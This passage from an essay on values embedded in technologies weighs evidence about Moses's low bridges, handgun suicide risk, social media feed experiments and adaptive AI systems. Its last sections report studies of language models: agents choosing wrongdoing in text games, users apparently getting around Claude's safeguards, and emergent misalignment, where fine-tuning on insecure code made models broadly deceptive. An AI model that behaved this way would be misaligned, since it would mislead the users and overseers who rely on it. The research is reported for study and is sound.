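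The defender may add that people choose the weights and the alternative, so the verdict reflects their choices rather than the app. This is a good objection to calling the app safe or dangerous without qualification, but it is weaker against claims that specify a context and an alternative. Changing the weights changes the app's total, but the app still has the same effect on someone with a controlling partner.

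"Compared with having no app, this one makes people with controlling partners less safe" is a factual claim that researchers could find false. A defender of neutrality who accepts it can consistently refuse to call the result an embedded disvalue, as long as "value" means something that only people can hold or something an artefact must have for its own sake. But the defender can no longer say that the app's design makes no difference and the partner alone explains the danger. An engineer who shares Pitt's view of values would have the same reason to add the button as one who shares Brey's.

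## What do the overpass, the gun and the social media feed show when they are examined?

The figures for the location app were imaginary, but the debate about embedded values also relies on real artefacts that historians and scientists have examined. Robert Moses's low bridges, the gun and the social media feed are among the most familiar. For each, it helps to separate what somebody intended, what the design tends to do and what happened, because good evidence about one can be poor evidence about the others.

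### Two interviews and a yardstick

Winner wrote in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that some two hundred overpasses on Long Island were low because Moses wanted to discourage buses from using his parkways, the landscaped roads that led to the island's parks. Some overpasses had as little as nine feet (2.7 metres) of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. White families with cars could drive to Jones Beach, his most admired park, but poor and black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, could not take a bus along the same roads. Moses also vetoed a plan to extend the railway to the beach.

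Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Bernward Joerges traced Caro's evidence to two interviews and could find no earlier source for Moses's supposed intention. One interview was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer whom Moses had reportedly told to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, who remembered noticing the low bridges from his car, buying a yardstick and measuring one at eleven feet. Koppelman knew the height but only inferred the reason for it, so the claim about Moses's motive depends on Shapiro, who was recalling events from decades before.

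Caro claims less than many who retell his account. In the passage quoted in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, he writes that buses could still reach the beach by local roads, but that this made the trip "discouragingly long and arduous". He adds that black groups who chartered buses found it hard to get the permits they needed to enter state parks. Joerges quotes a later version from a sociology journal in which the parkways are the only way to the beaches.

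### Rules, timetables and bridge heights

Joerges's most damaging objection is that Moses did not need low bridges to keep buses off his parkways, because the rules already banned them. American parkways excluded buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles, a practice that went back to the carriage drives of nineteenth-century parks. Joerges knew of one exception, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, where the bus companies won a long dispute. Engineers who wrote to him also told him that higher bridges would have cost much more.

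Joerges also points out that black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by other routes, since the island had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads. In 1951 Moses told the mayor that an 80-cent one-way fare was keeping low-income families away from Jones Beach and sending them to overcrowded Coney Island. Joerges calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and says he was, like most of his class at the time, a "structural racist", but finds no explicitly racist scheme.

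The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied in the same issue of the journal with *Do Artefacts Have Ambivalence?* (1999), which ended with a bus timetable. The media scholar David Berry (2015) recalled on a historians' mailing list that they had discussed with the editor whether to publish the timetable alone, as the shortest refutation ever. Yet they declined to conclude that Winner was wrong and Joerges right. They called the story an "urban legend" and argued that nobody had established Moses's true intentions. In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges replied that his own version could indeed be told differently, and that he had deliberately chosen historians who were revising Moses's bad reputation.

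Timetables are good evidence against the claim that buses could not get to the beach. City Journal's *A Bridge Too Far* mentions one from the summer of 1937, with several daily routes from Flushing, in Queens. But they don't refute Caro, who wrote that buses had to take a longer route.

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, had always doubted the story. In 2017 he compared the clearances of the 20 original bridges, viaducts and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the period. Eastbound clearances on the Southern State averaged 107.6 inches (2.73 metres), and four were under eight feet. The Southern State's clearances were usually at least a foot lower than those on the other parkways, according to Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*. Campanella concluded that Shapiro appeared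 to be right.

The measurements weaken the suggestion that Moses just built as everyone else did, but they are weaker evidence of his reasons. History News Network's *Fact Check*, which reprints parts of a Washington Post investigation, quotes the Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson as writing that "Caro is wrong". Jackson's source was Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, who attributed their height to cost. A very low bridge fits that explanation as well as it fits Shapiro's. Vollmer and Shapiro both worked on Moses's projects but gave different explanations, and we have both second-hand.

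The measurements also don't show that building the bridges lower changed who could reach the beach. If bridges on the other parkways were a foot or so higher, they cleared about ten feet, and Winner's twelve-foot bus would have hit them too. The difference would have mattered only for vehicles between about nine and ten feet tall. It is therefore a clue to what Moses wanted, but it doesn't establish what effect the bridges had.

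### What is left of the overpass?

The physical claim still holds. A low bridge stops tall vehicles, and bus drivers who stray onto the Southern State Parkway occasionally crash into one even now. The claim about Moses's intention may be true but is unproven. If he built the overpasses low to save money, they do not embody racism on van de Poel and Kroes's account.

The social effect is harder to establish. While the ban on buses was in force, higher bridges would not have let any through legally, so the low bridges would have mattered only if somebody lifted the ban. Caro reports that Shapiro gave this as the reason for them, saying that politicians can change a law but a bridge is hard to tear down. If Shapiro was right, Moses built the bridges low to keep buses out in case the ban was lifted, and the bridges had a tendency to exclude buses even in years when it made no difference.

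Jones Beach did stay largely white, but fares, permits and the lack of a railway line may all have contributed, and Joerges adds that black families had many reasons to go elsewhere. No historian has established how much of the effect was due to the bridges. City Journal notes that fewer than 5 per cent of New York City's residents were black in 1930, so most of the people low bridges could have excluded in the early years were working-class whites. Class prejudice therefore describes the effect better than racism does, though this doesn't rule out a racist motive.

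To guard against these doubts, Miller assumes only for the sake of argument that the story is true. Heyndels instead considers an imaginary overpass enough, but an imaginary one can't show that any actual bridge has harmed anyone.

Winner's general argument depends less on the overpass story than the story's fame suggests, because he wrote that technologies can have politics without any conspiracy. For example, the disability movement of the 1970s drew attention to buses, buildings and pavements that shut disabled people out of public life, and Winner attributed those designs mostly to long neglect.

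Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onwards, is more detailed. Each machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. As far as Winner knew, nobody thought the inventors had planned this.

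The harvester illustrates Brey's view better than the overpass does, because the machine's price and size help to explain the result whatever its inventors wanted. But the figures only compare one period with another, and some small farms might have disappeared for other reasons. To find out how many, researchers would need to compare California with a similar place where farmers kept picking by hand.

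### Handguns and suicide in California

Studdert, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made this kind of comparison for guns in *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California*, which studied 26.3 million adult Californians who had not owned a handgun before. According to Stanford Medicine's *Handgun ownership associated with much higher suicide risk* (2020), it was the largest study of handgun ownership and suicide, and the first to track suicide risk from the day owners acquired their first handgun.

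The researchers followed these people from October 2004 until the end of 2016 at the latest. Of the whole group, 676,425 acquired at least one handgun in that time and 17,894 died by suicide, 6,691 of them with a firearm. *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* compares male owners with other men and female owners with other women. It adjusts for age, race and ethnicity, and ownership of rifles or shotguns, and allows the underlying death rate to differ between neighbourhoods.

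The results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, owners were dying at twice the rate of comparable non-owners.

| | Suicide by any method | Suicide by firearm |
|---|---|---|
| **Men who owned handguns** | 3.34 | 7.82 |
| **Women who owned handguns** | 7.16 | 35.15 |

Handguns may have contributed to these deaths even if their makers intended none of them. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the handgun and how much from the people who buy one. Some people may buy a gun because they have already decided to die. There are signs of this in the data, since the risk of suicide by firearm peaked immediately after the first acquisition.

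But Studdert and colleagues also found that 52 per cent of the owners' firearm suicides happened more than a year after they first acquired a handgun. Few people buy a gun intending to kill themselves a decade later, yet *Suicide, Gun Ownership Go Hand in Hand* in Physician's Weekly reports that the risk was still relatively high after twelve years.

The study also found that gun owners did not have higher rates of suicide by other methods. If owners were simply more suicidal than other people, one might expect their rates to be higher for every method. The finding helps test that explanation but doesn't settle it, because a suicidal person with a gun at home may be more likely to use it than any other method. An owner who would otherwise have died another way would then be counted only in the firearm figures.

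More recent research gives another reason for caution when comparing gun buyers with non-buyers. *Nonresponse to an item assessing firearm ownership* (2024) reports that gun owners in a survey were more likely than non-owners to have had suicidal thoughts in the past month. Earlier studies had found similar rates of suicidal thoughts in households with and without guns. The paper tentatively suggests that the findings differ because the population of gun owners has changed, for instance because more women now own firearms.

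A calculation can show how large a hidden difference between owners and non-owners would have to be. The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a measure called the E-value in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017). For a risk ratio R greater than 1, it is:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

Suicide is rare enough that the hazard ratio can be used as R. For men, E = 3.34 + √(3.34 × 2.34) ≈ 6.1. To explain the whole result, an unmeasured trait would have to be about six times as common among male owners as among other men and also multiply the risk of suicide by about six. A trait with a weaker link to ownership would need a stronger link to suicide, and vice versa. For women, E is about 13.8.

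An acute suicidal crisis could be that strong a factor in the weeks around a purchase, but it is much harder to think of a trait that would still produce such a gap years later. A smaller difference between the groups could easily account for part of the result, though, so we should not read 3.34 as the exact effect of the gun.

The best way to separate a gun's effect from its buyer's traits is to study people who live with a gun that someone else bought. Matthew Miller, a public health researcher who worked on the 2020 study, did this with colleagues in *Suicide Deaths Among Women in California Living With Handgun Owners* (2022). They followed 9.5 million women who owned no handgun and at first lived in homes without one. Women who began living with a handgun owner then died by suicide at 1.43 times the rate of women in handgun-free homes, and by firearm suicide at 4.32 times the rate.

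These women hadn't bought the gun, so a wish to own one can't explain the difference. The households may still have differed in other ways, such as how happy the couples were. We should expect the smaller ratio if some of the owners' extra risk comes from who they are, but also if the women had less access to the gun than its owner had.

In *Handgun purchasing characteristics and firearm suicide risk*, Schleimer, Kagawa and Laqueur (2021) matched each handgun purchaser who had died by firearm suicide with five purchasers of the same gender who were still at risk. Because everyone in the comparison had bought a handgun, the study can help identify which buyers are in danger but not how much owning a handgun adds to the risk. Among Californians who died by suicide, 83.8 per cent of handgun owners were men, compared with 68.9 per cent of non-owners, according to *Updated Estimate of the Number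 of Extreme Risk Protection Orders* (2024). A study that grouped the sexes together could therefore mistake a difference between men and women for an effect of guns.

These studies make it very likely that a handgun in the home raises the risk of death for someone who becomes suicidal. Firearms are the most lethal method of suicide, which explains the higher risk. This does not mean that owning a handgun makes people want to die. The evidence fits Klenk's conditional idea of an affordance, in which an artefact makes an outcome more likely for a person who is trying to bring it about. Many people without a gun survive a suicidal crisis, which contradicts the idea that a determined person would always have found another way.

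Most handguns are never involved in a suicide. The 2024 paper counts 1,216 handgun owners who died by suicide, about 0.2 per cent of those who acquired a handgun during the Californian study. An owner's untroubled record therefore doesn't show that the gun is safe, just as a driver can't conclude that brakes are sound because they haven't failed yet.

Handgun owners' overall death rate was no higher than that of non-owners, but this may be because people who buy handguns are healthier than average to begin with. Fewer deaths from diseases such as cancer and heart disease could hide the additional suicides in the total.

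All these studies compare having a handgun with not having one. That is the right comparison for a family deciding whether to keep a gun, but it is little help to a designer. To learn whether a feature such as a lock that only the owner can open matters, researchers would have to compare handguns with and without it.

### Changing the feed while the users stay the same

Social media companies make this kind of comparison all the time, because they can show different versions of a product to different users. A feed is the stream of posts a user sees on opening an app, and a ranking system decides their order. Like van de Poel's recommender, such systems are usually designed to give people more of what holds their attention. When Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023, the formula scored each post by how likely the user was to like it, repost it, reply to it and so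 on. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

People reply to posts that annoy them as well as to posts they enjoy, so a formula like this might favour angry material without anyone intending it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the posts that Twitter's ranking selected for users with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those the ranking selected expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the most recent ones. Users also said they did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected.

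That is good evidence about what the ranking shows people, but not about how it affects them. To learn that, researchers need to assign feeds at random. The groups should then be alike on average in age, politics and temperament, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the feed. The gun studies could only approximate random assignment by statistical adjustment.

The first large experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Academics and researchers from Meta, which owns both platforms, published them together in 2023. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil language on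 Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. After three months, their political attitudes did not differ significantly from those of users who had kept the usual ranking.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, left the ranking in place but cut how much people saw from sources who shared their politics by about a third. This too had no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. Many readers concluded from these results that feeds have little influence on politics.

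Two experiments on X complicate that conclusion. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed users' feeds without the company's help. Volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension moved these posts down for some users and up for others, while control groups kept their usual order.

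The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group. Those who saw more felt about two points colder. This is a small change for any one person, but a striking one after ten days. Piccardi and colleagues compare it with the amount by which such feelings had worsened across the United States in about three years.

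*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned users to either X's ranked feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions. They were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and they viewed the criminal investigations into Donald Trump less favourably. Users who switched in the other direction showed no comparable change.

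| Experiment | What changed | Participants | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram: newest posts first | 23,391 and 21,373 | Three months | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook: a third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 | Three months | No measurable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X: hostile political posts lower or higher | 1,256 | Ten days | About two points out of 100, in either direction |
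| Gauthier and colleagues | X: ranking on or off | 4,965 | Seven weeks | More conservative views when switched on, no comparable change when switched off |

### Why do the results differ?

The shortest experiment found a clear effect and the longest ones found none, so length alone can't explain the difference. The teams also compared different things, which matters more. Replacing a ranking with a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it removed some incivility and added untrustworthy material, which could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions. Piccardi's team instead changed the position of one kind of post and measured the attitude those posts were most likely to affect.

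Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on hostility between the parties. This is compatible with Piccardi's result because Gauthier's study compared two whole feeds. A ranking may have little effect on hostility overall even though hostile posts on their own make it worse.

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking promoted conservative posts and showed fewer from traditional news organisations. Users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. Someone who leaves the ranked feed after years of using it will therefore still be partly affected by it, through the accounts they follow.

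This may explain the earlier results from Facebook and Instagram, where people normally used the ranked feed. Guess and colleagues could observe what happened when they turned the ranking off, but not how it had affected people when they first used it. However, most of the X users who began with a chronological feed had chosen it. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within each group, but the groups may differ, and newcomers to the ranked feed may have been unusually open to its influence.

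As with the two location apps, a design can look better or worse depending on what we compare it with, and the alternative can also change during an experiment. *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) pointed out that Meta introduced emergency measures around the 2020 election, which reduced misinformation in the ordinary Facebook feed. The people who kept the usual ranking were therefore using a more careful version of it than they normally would.

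Each of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users, while everyone else went on posting as before, so they can't measure the effect of changing everyone's feed. If X moved hostile posts down for all its users, politicians and activists who want attention might write differently, and the effect could be much larger than two points. It could also be smaller if they learned to express the same hostility in words that the language model doesn't recognise.

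### When is a difference a value?

Random assignment is the closest research comes to showing that a design itself makes a difference. In Piccardi's experiment, the groups being compared had similar opinions at the start, used the same platform and drew on the same supply of posts. They saw the posts in different orders, and ten days later their feelings differed. Anyone who maintains that only users matter, not the technology, has to explain why similar users came to feel differently.

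Pitt could accept this result, as he could the numbers for the location app, because a two-point change in feelings is not a value, just as a height on his blueprint is not. To call hostile ranking a disvalue, we have to add that it is bad for people to feel colder towards their political opponents. Many people would agree, but someone who thinks the other party is a threat to democracy may think coldness is the right response, and a larger sample would not change that person's mind.

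The value of the conservative shift on X is even more open to dispute. A progressive may see it as a harm to democracy, while a conservative may welcome it as a correction of bias in traditional media. They might still agree that a company shouldn't move people's opinions in either direction without telling them. The disvalue would then be a loss of autonomy, and they would have to explain why a feed's ranking threatens autonomy more than a newspaper's choice of front page does.

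The chronological feed also has tendencies of its own, so it doesn't help to call it neutral and treat every departure from it as a bias. Showing the newest posts first favours people who post often, and on Facebook it also led to users seeing more content from untrustworthy sources.

The evidence about handguns leaves less room for moral disagreement, because almost everyone thinks a death by suicide is a terrible loss. People still disagree about how to weigh that risk against the protection some owners hope for. The dispute about the overpass is over whether the bridges kept poor or black families from a public beach. Hardly anyone now defends excluding them, so if historians could show that the bridges had done it, few people would hesitate to condemn it.

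## Can an embedded value change after the artefact has been made?

If New York lifted its ban on buses, Moses's low bridges would begin to block them, even though nobody had altered the bridges. Klenk objects to the intentional account partly because it seems to fix an artefact's value once the designers have finished. But the object, the way people use it, its surroundings, and the values by which people judge it can all change after that. The three main accounts treat these changes differently, as the bench with bars shows.

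| What changes | Example | Account based on tendencies | Account based on intentions | Account based on affordances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object | The council saws off the bars | The bench no longer tends to prevent sleep | The bench has a new design, perhaps with a new aim | The bench allows lying down |
| Its use | Rough sleepers lay a board across the bars | The bench prevents less sleep as the trick spreads | People who teach the trick have designed a new use plan | Anyone with a board can lie down |
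| Its surroundings | A night shelter opens next door | The bars work as before, but few people need the bench at night | Nothing changes | The bench still refuses lying down, at less cost to people |
| The values | Residents who approved of the bars come to think them unjust | The tendency is the same, but residents now count it as a harm | The aim is the same, but residents now condemn it | The refusal is the same, but residents now see a reason to oppose it |

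### Repair, neglect and redesign

A repair, such as replacing a worn part, is usually meant to keep an artefact as it was. Steinert (2024), in *Maintenance of Value and the Value of Maintenance*, argues that philosophers have concentrated on design and overlooked maintenance, which keeps an artefact's values in existence. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, a repair preserves a value if it preserves the function that designers gave the artefact for the sake of that value. On Klenk's account, the repair has to preserve the artefact's affordances.

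A repair can keep an artefact working but remove a value embedded in it. For example, if a technician replaces a lift's worn buttons with a touchscreen, the lift still carries people between floors, but a blind passenger can no longer operate it alone. Both accounts imply that the lift has lost a value if its designers chose raised buttons for the sake of blind people, but only Klenk's account implies this if they chose them to save money.

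Maintenance can also introduce values that the designers never intended. Steinert's example is a social media platform built to hold people's attention. If engineers later reduce its notifications because users have become addicted, the platform's affordances change and it comes closer to promoting healthy social contact.

Steinert's claim that maintaining a technology also maintains its values holds only if everything else stays the same. If engineers keep a sea dike at its original height while the sea rises by half a metre, the dike protects the town less than it used to, even in perfect repair. They can preserve its value only by changing the dike. Steinert allows for this by counting upgrades as maintenance. But "maintenance" then covers both keeping a dike as it was and rebuilding it, so we can't tell whether a dike's value has survived just from knowing that it was maintained.

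Steinert also considers what happens after people stop using an artefact. Many old computers end up in the Global South, where people take them apart or dump them. Brey's definition leaves out any harm this causes, because it covers only the consequences of an artefact's central uses, and throwing a laptop away isn't a use of it. Since nearly every laptop gets thrown away eventually, an account of its tendencies should include this stage.

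### New uses

People *appropriate* an artefact when they make it serve their own purposes. Ron Eglash, who studies how communities do this, distinguishes reinterpretation, adaptation and reinvention. In reinterpretation, people change only what the artefact means to them, as when a town keeps a prison watchtower as a memorial to the prisoners. In adaptation, they use one of the artefact's existing capacities for something new, as when a preacher records sermons on cassettes. In reinvention, they rebuild the artefact, as low-rider owners rebuild their cars.

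The watchtower now expresses remembrance, although a guard could still use it as before. Reinterpreting an artefact can therefore change the value it expresses without changing its physical capacities. Reinvention changes the object itself, so it can count as redesign on every account.

Adaptation is a harder case because the accounts differ on when the value changes. On van de Poel's account, the cassette player's values can change as soon as the preacher passes on the new use plan. On Brey's, they change only when listening to sermons has become a central use, which could take years.

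On Klenk's account, the value may not change. If the rifle in his example affords shooting even on an uninhabited planet, then the player could already play sermons when it left the factory, and the preacher merely discovered this. Klenk could reply that the player acquired the affordance when somebody first recorded a sermon, but that would be a change in the player's surroundings. He criticised the intentional account for failing to allow for repurposing, but his own account doesn't clearly handle this case better.

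### New surroundings

An artefact's surroundings can change because somebody moves it, as with the cash machine that a bank installed where few people could read. They can also change while it stays in place, for instance when a better alternative becomes available. The formula for tendencies compares an artefact with a stated alternative, so using a different alternative can change the result even if the artefact stays the same.

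Suppose that in 1970 a car and its typical rival both gave drivers a 0.90 chance of surviving a certain kind of crash. The car's safety score was 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. If a typical car today gives drivers a 0.98 chance, the old car scores 0.90 − 0.98 = −0.08. (These numbers are invented.) The old car protects its driver as well as before, but anyone who buys it today gives up protection that other cars would provide.

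On van de Poel and Kroes's account, the old car can still embody safety, because its engineers designed it to protect people and it does so as well as it ever did. It is also reasonable to judge the car against today's cars, and only that comparison helps someone deciding what to buy.

### New values

Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, describe five ways in which values change, following the taxonomy in van de Poel's *Design for value change* (2018):

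- A new value emerges, as sustainability did for energy technology.
- An old value becomes relevant to a technology. Studies found that noise from wind turbines could harm the health of people living nearby, so designers now have to consider health.
- Priorities shift. Car designers first concentrated on protecting the people inside and later gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians.
- A value changes its meaning. People used to understand privacy mainly as having a space of their own, and now think more about control over their data.
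- People derive new requirements from a value. The European Union outlawed battery cages, although animal welfare was not a new concern.

The wind turbines disturbed their neighbours before anyone studied the noise, and people valued health long before there were turbines. The change was in people's knowledge of a tendency the turbines already had.

A hen in a battery cage had no more room in 1960 than in the year of the ban, so it is unclear whether the cage acquired a disvalue or people came to notice one it already had. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, distinguishes changes in what people value from changes in what is valuable. Realists, who think that values don't depend on anyone's attitudes, would say that the cage was bad all along. On a theory that reduces values to desires, the cage could have become bad when people's desires changed.

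Van de Poel suggests treating value change as a change in people's *justified beliefs* about what is valuable, for instance because of new evidence or experience. This lets us say that a farmer in 1960 may have had an excuse, without implying that the cage was harmless then. It also fits Brey's account well, because the cage's tendency to confine hens never changed.

Artefacts can also help change the values by which people judge them. Van de Poel's example is the contraceptive pill, which reached the Netherlands around 1963. By then, many Dutch people privately held more liberal views about sex, but traditional morality still dominated in public. Doctors had been reluctant to prescribe unreliable contraceptives for fear of contributing to abortions, and the pill removed that objection. Taking it was also less taboo than using a condom, because women didn't take it only when they had sex,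 and some took it for medical reasons. By 1976, 40 per cent of Dutch women used it.

The abortion rate nevertheless hardly changed. One explanation is that although the pill prevented unplanned pregnancies, it also led people to see pregnancy as something they could plan, so they became less willing to accept an accidental one.

This makes the pill's embedded values hard to judge. The pill encouraged vice by the public morality of 1960, but it promotes freedom by the morality it helped to establish. Its defenders can't rely only on most people's approval today, because the pill helped to produce that approval. They need reasons to think the newer morality is better. Van de Poel doesn't judge the sexual revolution, but he thinks it changed people's views about what is acceptable, not what really is acceptable.

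Designers can prepare for changes they can't predict. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of the internet, which stores information indefinitely although many people now want websites to forget them. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend adaptable products, such as software with settings that users can change. They also recommend designs that would be good enough under several sets of values over designs that are ideal under today's. However, adaptability can also make it easy for people to remove a good value from a product.

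### Systems that change themselves

Some systems adapt without anyone redesigning them. In 2020, van de Poel extended his account to *artificial agents*, which he defines as computer systems and robots that act autonomously, interact with their surroundings and adapt to them. He doesn't consider them moral agents, because they have no intentions of their own. Like dikes, they can embody values because people design them. But he says an artificial agent can also *disembody* a value by adapting so that it no longer serves that value in normal circumstances.

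Suppose a hospital's scheduling program puts the sickest patients first, but also learns from the staff's corrections. The staff often move forward patients who complain, and after a year the program does this on its own. It no longer embodies fairness, although no engineer changed the code. To prevent this, van de Poel recommends that people monitor such systems and redesign them when necessary. He also suggests giving the systems some rules they cannot alter.

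Adaptation can also help an agent keep serving a value in conditions its designers did not foresee. But van de Poel does not think an agent can come to embody a *new* value just by learning. He distinguishes agents that designers build from the top down, starting from an ethical theory or set of values, from agents that learn values from the bottom up, through contact with their surroundings. In his view, bottom-up agents begin with no embodied values and may pick up disvalues. Because embodiment requires a designer's intention, the values they learn don't count as embodied unless somebody later adopts them by redesigning the system.

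This makes the account lopsided. It implies that the scheduling program can lose fairness by learning but can't acquire favouritism that way, even though the program now reliably favours patients who complain. Suppose the hospital gives a copy of the program, with learning switched off, to another hospital whose staff never favour such patients. If the copy still moves complaining patients forward, the tendency belongs to the program and not just to the first hospital's staff.

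Van de Poel's verdict is credible as a claim about where the favouritism came from. The designers didn't build it in, and they may be to blame only for letting the program learn from such corrections. But the program may still have the disvalue, just as a dent is part of a car although no designer planned it.

A value that a system learns can also be one that its developers designed. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, specify little of a model's behaviour line by line. They choose examples and rewards, and training adjusts the model's internal settings to fit them. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have, and generally favours cultivating good values and judgement over imposing strict rules. If this training makes a model honest, the model seems to meet van de Poel's conditions for embodying honesty, because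 its developers intended that result and brought it about. But Anthropic also admits that it "can't be certain that the model will stick to our preferred values", so someone has to check whether it does.

### Moral choices in text games

Swoboda and Lauwaert argued in 2024 that AI can embody moral values, using results that Pan and colleagues had published a year earlier. Pan's team tested artificial agents on 134 text-based games, in which the player reads about a situation and chooses what to do. They labelled the scenes and actions for 13 kinds of wrongdoing, including killing, stealing, spying and unfairness. Many of the games reward bad behaviour. In one scene, the player can make progress by shooting an enemy whom a friend is already holding at gunpoint.

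The researchers tried two ways to make the agents behave better. They gave one agent an "artificial conscience", a language model that scores how immoral each possible action is and makes the agent less likely to choose the worst ones. They gave another agent, based on the language model GPT-4, a written instruction to be kind and not to lie, steal or harm others.

The agent with the artificial conscience behaved better than the same agent without it on 10 of the 13 measures, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. The instructed GPT-4 agent improved on every measure except deception, where it did slightly worse. An agent that the researchers also told to ignore the games' achievements behaved best overall. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the conscience was trained on examples that didn't clearly mark white lies as wrong, but they couldn't access the data that could confirm this.

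These models are now old, but the comparisons are still useful because the games stayed the same and only the agents changed. The additions evidently changed how the agents tended to act, at least in fiction. It is less clear what has the embedded value. Anyone can delete an instruction from a prompt, so it seems better to attribute the improvement to GPT-4 and the instruction together.

Swoboda and Lauwaert also shift between two senses of "embedded". Their test of expected effects implies that honesty is embedded in a cash machine that reliably shows customers their correct balance, but they deny that it is, because the machine doesn't represent moral concepts. Representing a moral concept isn't enough to promote a value, though, since a program could calculate how unfair each option is and choose the most unfair one. The experiments are persuasive because the agents' choices changed, not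 because the agents contained a moral score or instruction.

### Values in real conversations

Researchers choose the scenes in a game, so the results may not tell us much about ordinary use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations with Claude. The Anthropic team randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies relied more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and listed the values in each. The team defined a value as any normative consideration that seemed to guide Claude's response.

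This produced a list of 3,307 values. Five of them (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) made up nearly 24 per cent of all occurrences. Many others depended on the subject. For example, Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" when people asked about relationships and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events.

A value can be stable even if it appears only in certain conversations. For example, a model can have a lasting tendency to mention healthy boundaries whenever someone asks about a relationship.

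Sometimes, though, the value may come from the user. Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1 per cent of cases when it supported the user's values, but in 1.2 per cent when it strongly resisted them. It strongly resisted in 3.0 per cent of the conversations, mostly where users seemed to want harmful or unethical material. These conversations are probably the best evidence of the model's own tendencies, because Claude could not simply have been repeating what the user said.

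Huang and colleagues also found rare disvalues such as "dominance" and "amorality", and thought some users might have found ways around Claude's safeguards. Human reviewers judged the lists of values accurate 98.8 per cent of the time, but the team acknowledges that a Claude model may be inclined to see helpfulness in another Claude model's replies.

The study bears most directly on the expressive sense of an embedded value. It gives good evidence of what Claude tends to say, but the team didn't follow users to find out whether advice about healthy boundaries improved anyone's relationship. To show that Claude *promotes* healthy relationships, a critic would need an experiment like those on social media feeds.

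Developers also replace their models often, and a new model with the same name may express different values. In a later study, Anthropic compared the values that Claude expresses across models and languages, grouping thousands of values into a few dimensions based on which ones tend to occur together, such as warmth and encouragement. Differences between models count as redesign, even if users notice only that a familiar assistant has changed its tone.

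### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training could give a model broad disvalues that the training examples did not contain. They took a language model that its developer had already trained to be safe and trained it further on insecure code, which an attacker could exploit. As Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the model then sometimes behaved badly in reply to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

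Others have since repeated the experiment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse on all six tests after training on insecure code. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 19.5 points on a test of truthfulness. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares four families of models. The researchers trained one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from that of extra coding practice. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Alignment fell after the insecure training in all four families.

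The effect doesn't occur in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work that did not find it in Qwen3-32B. The paper also reports that models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more (r = −0.60).

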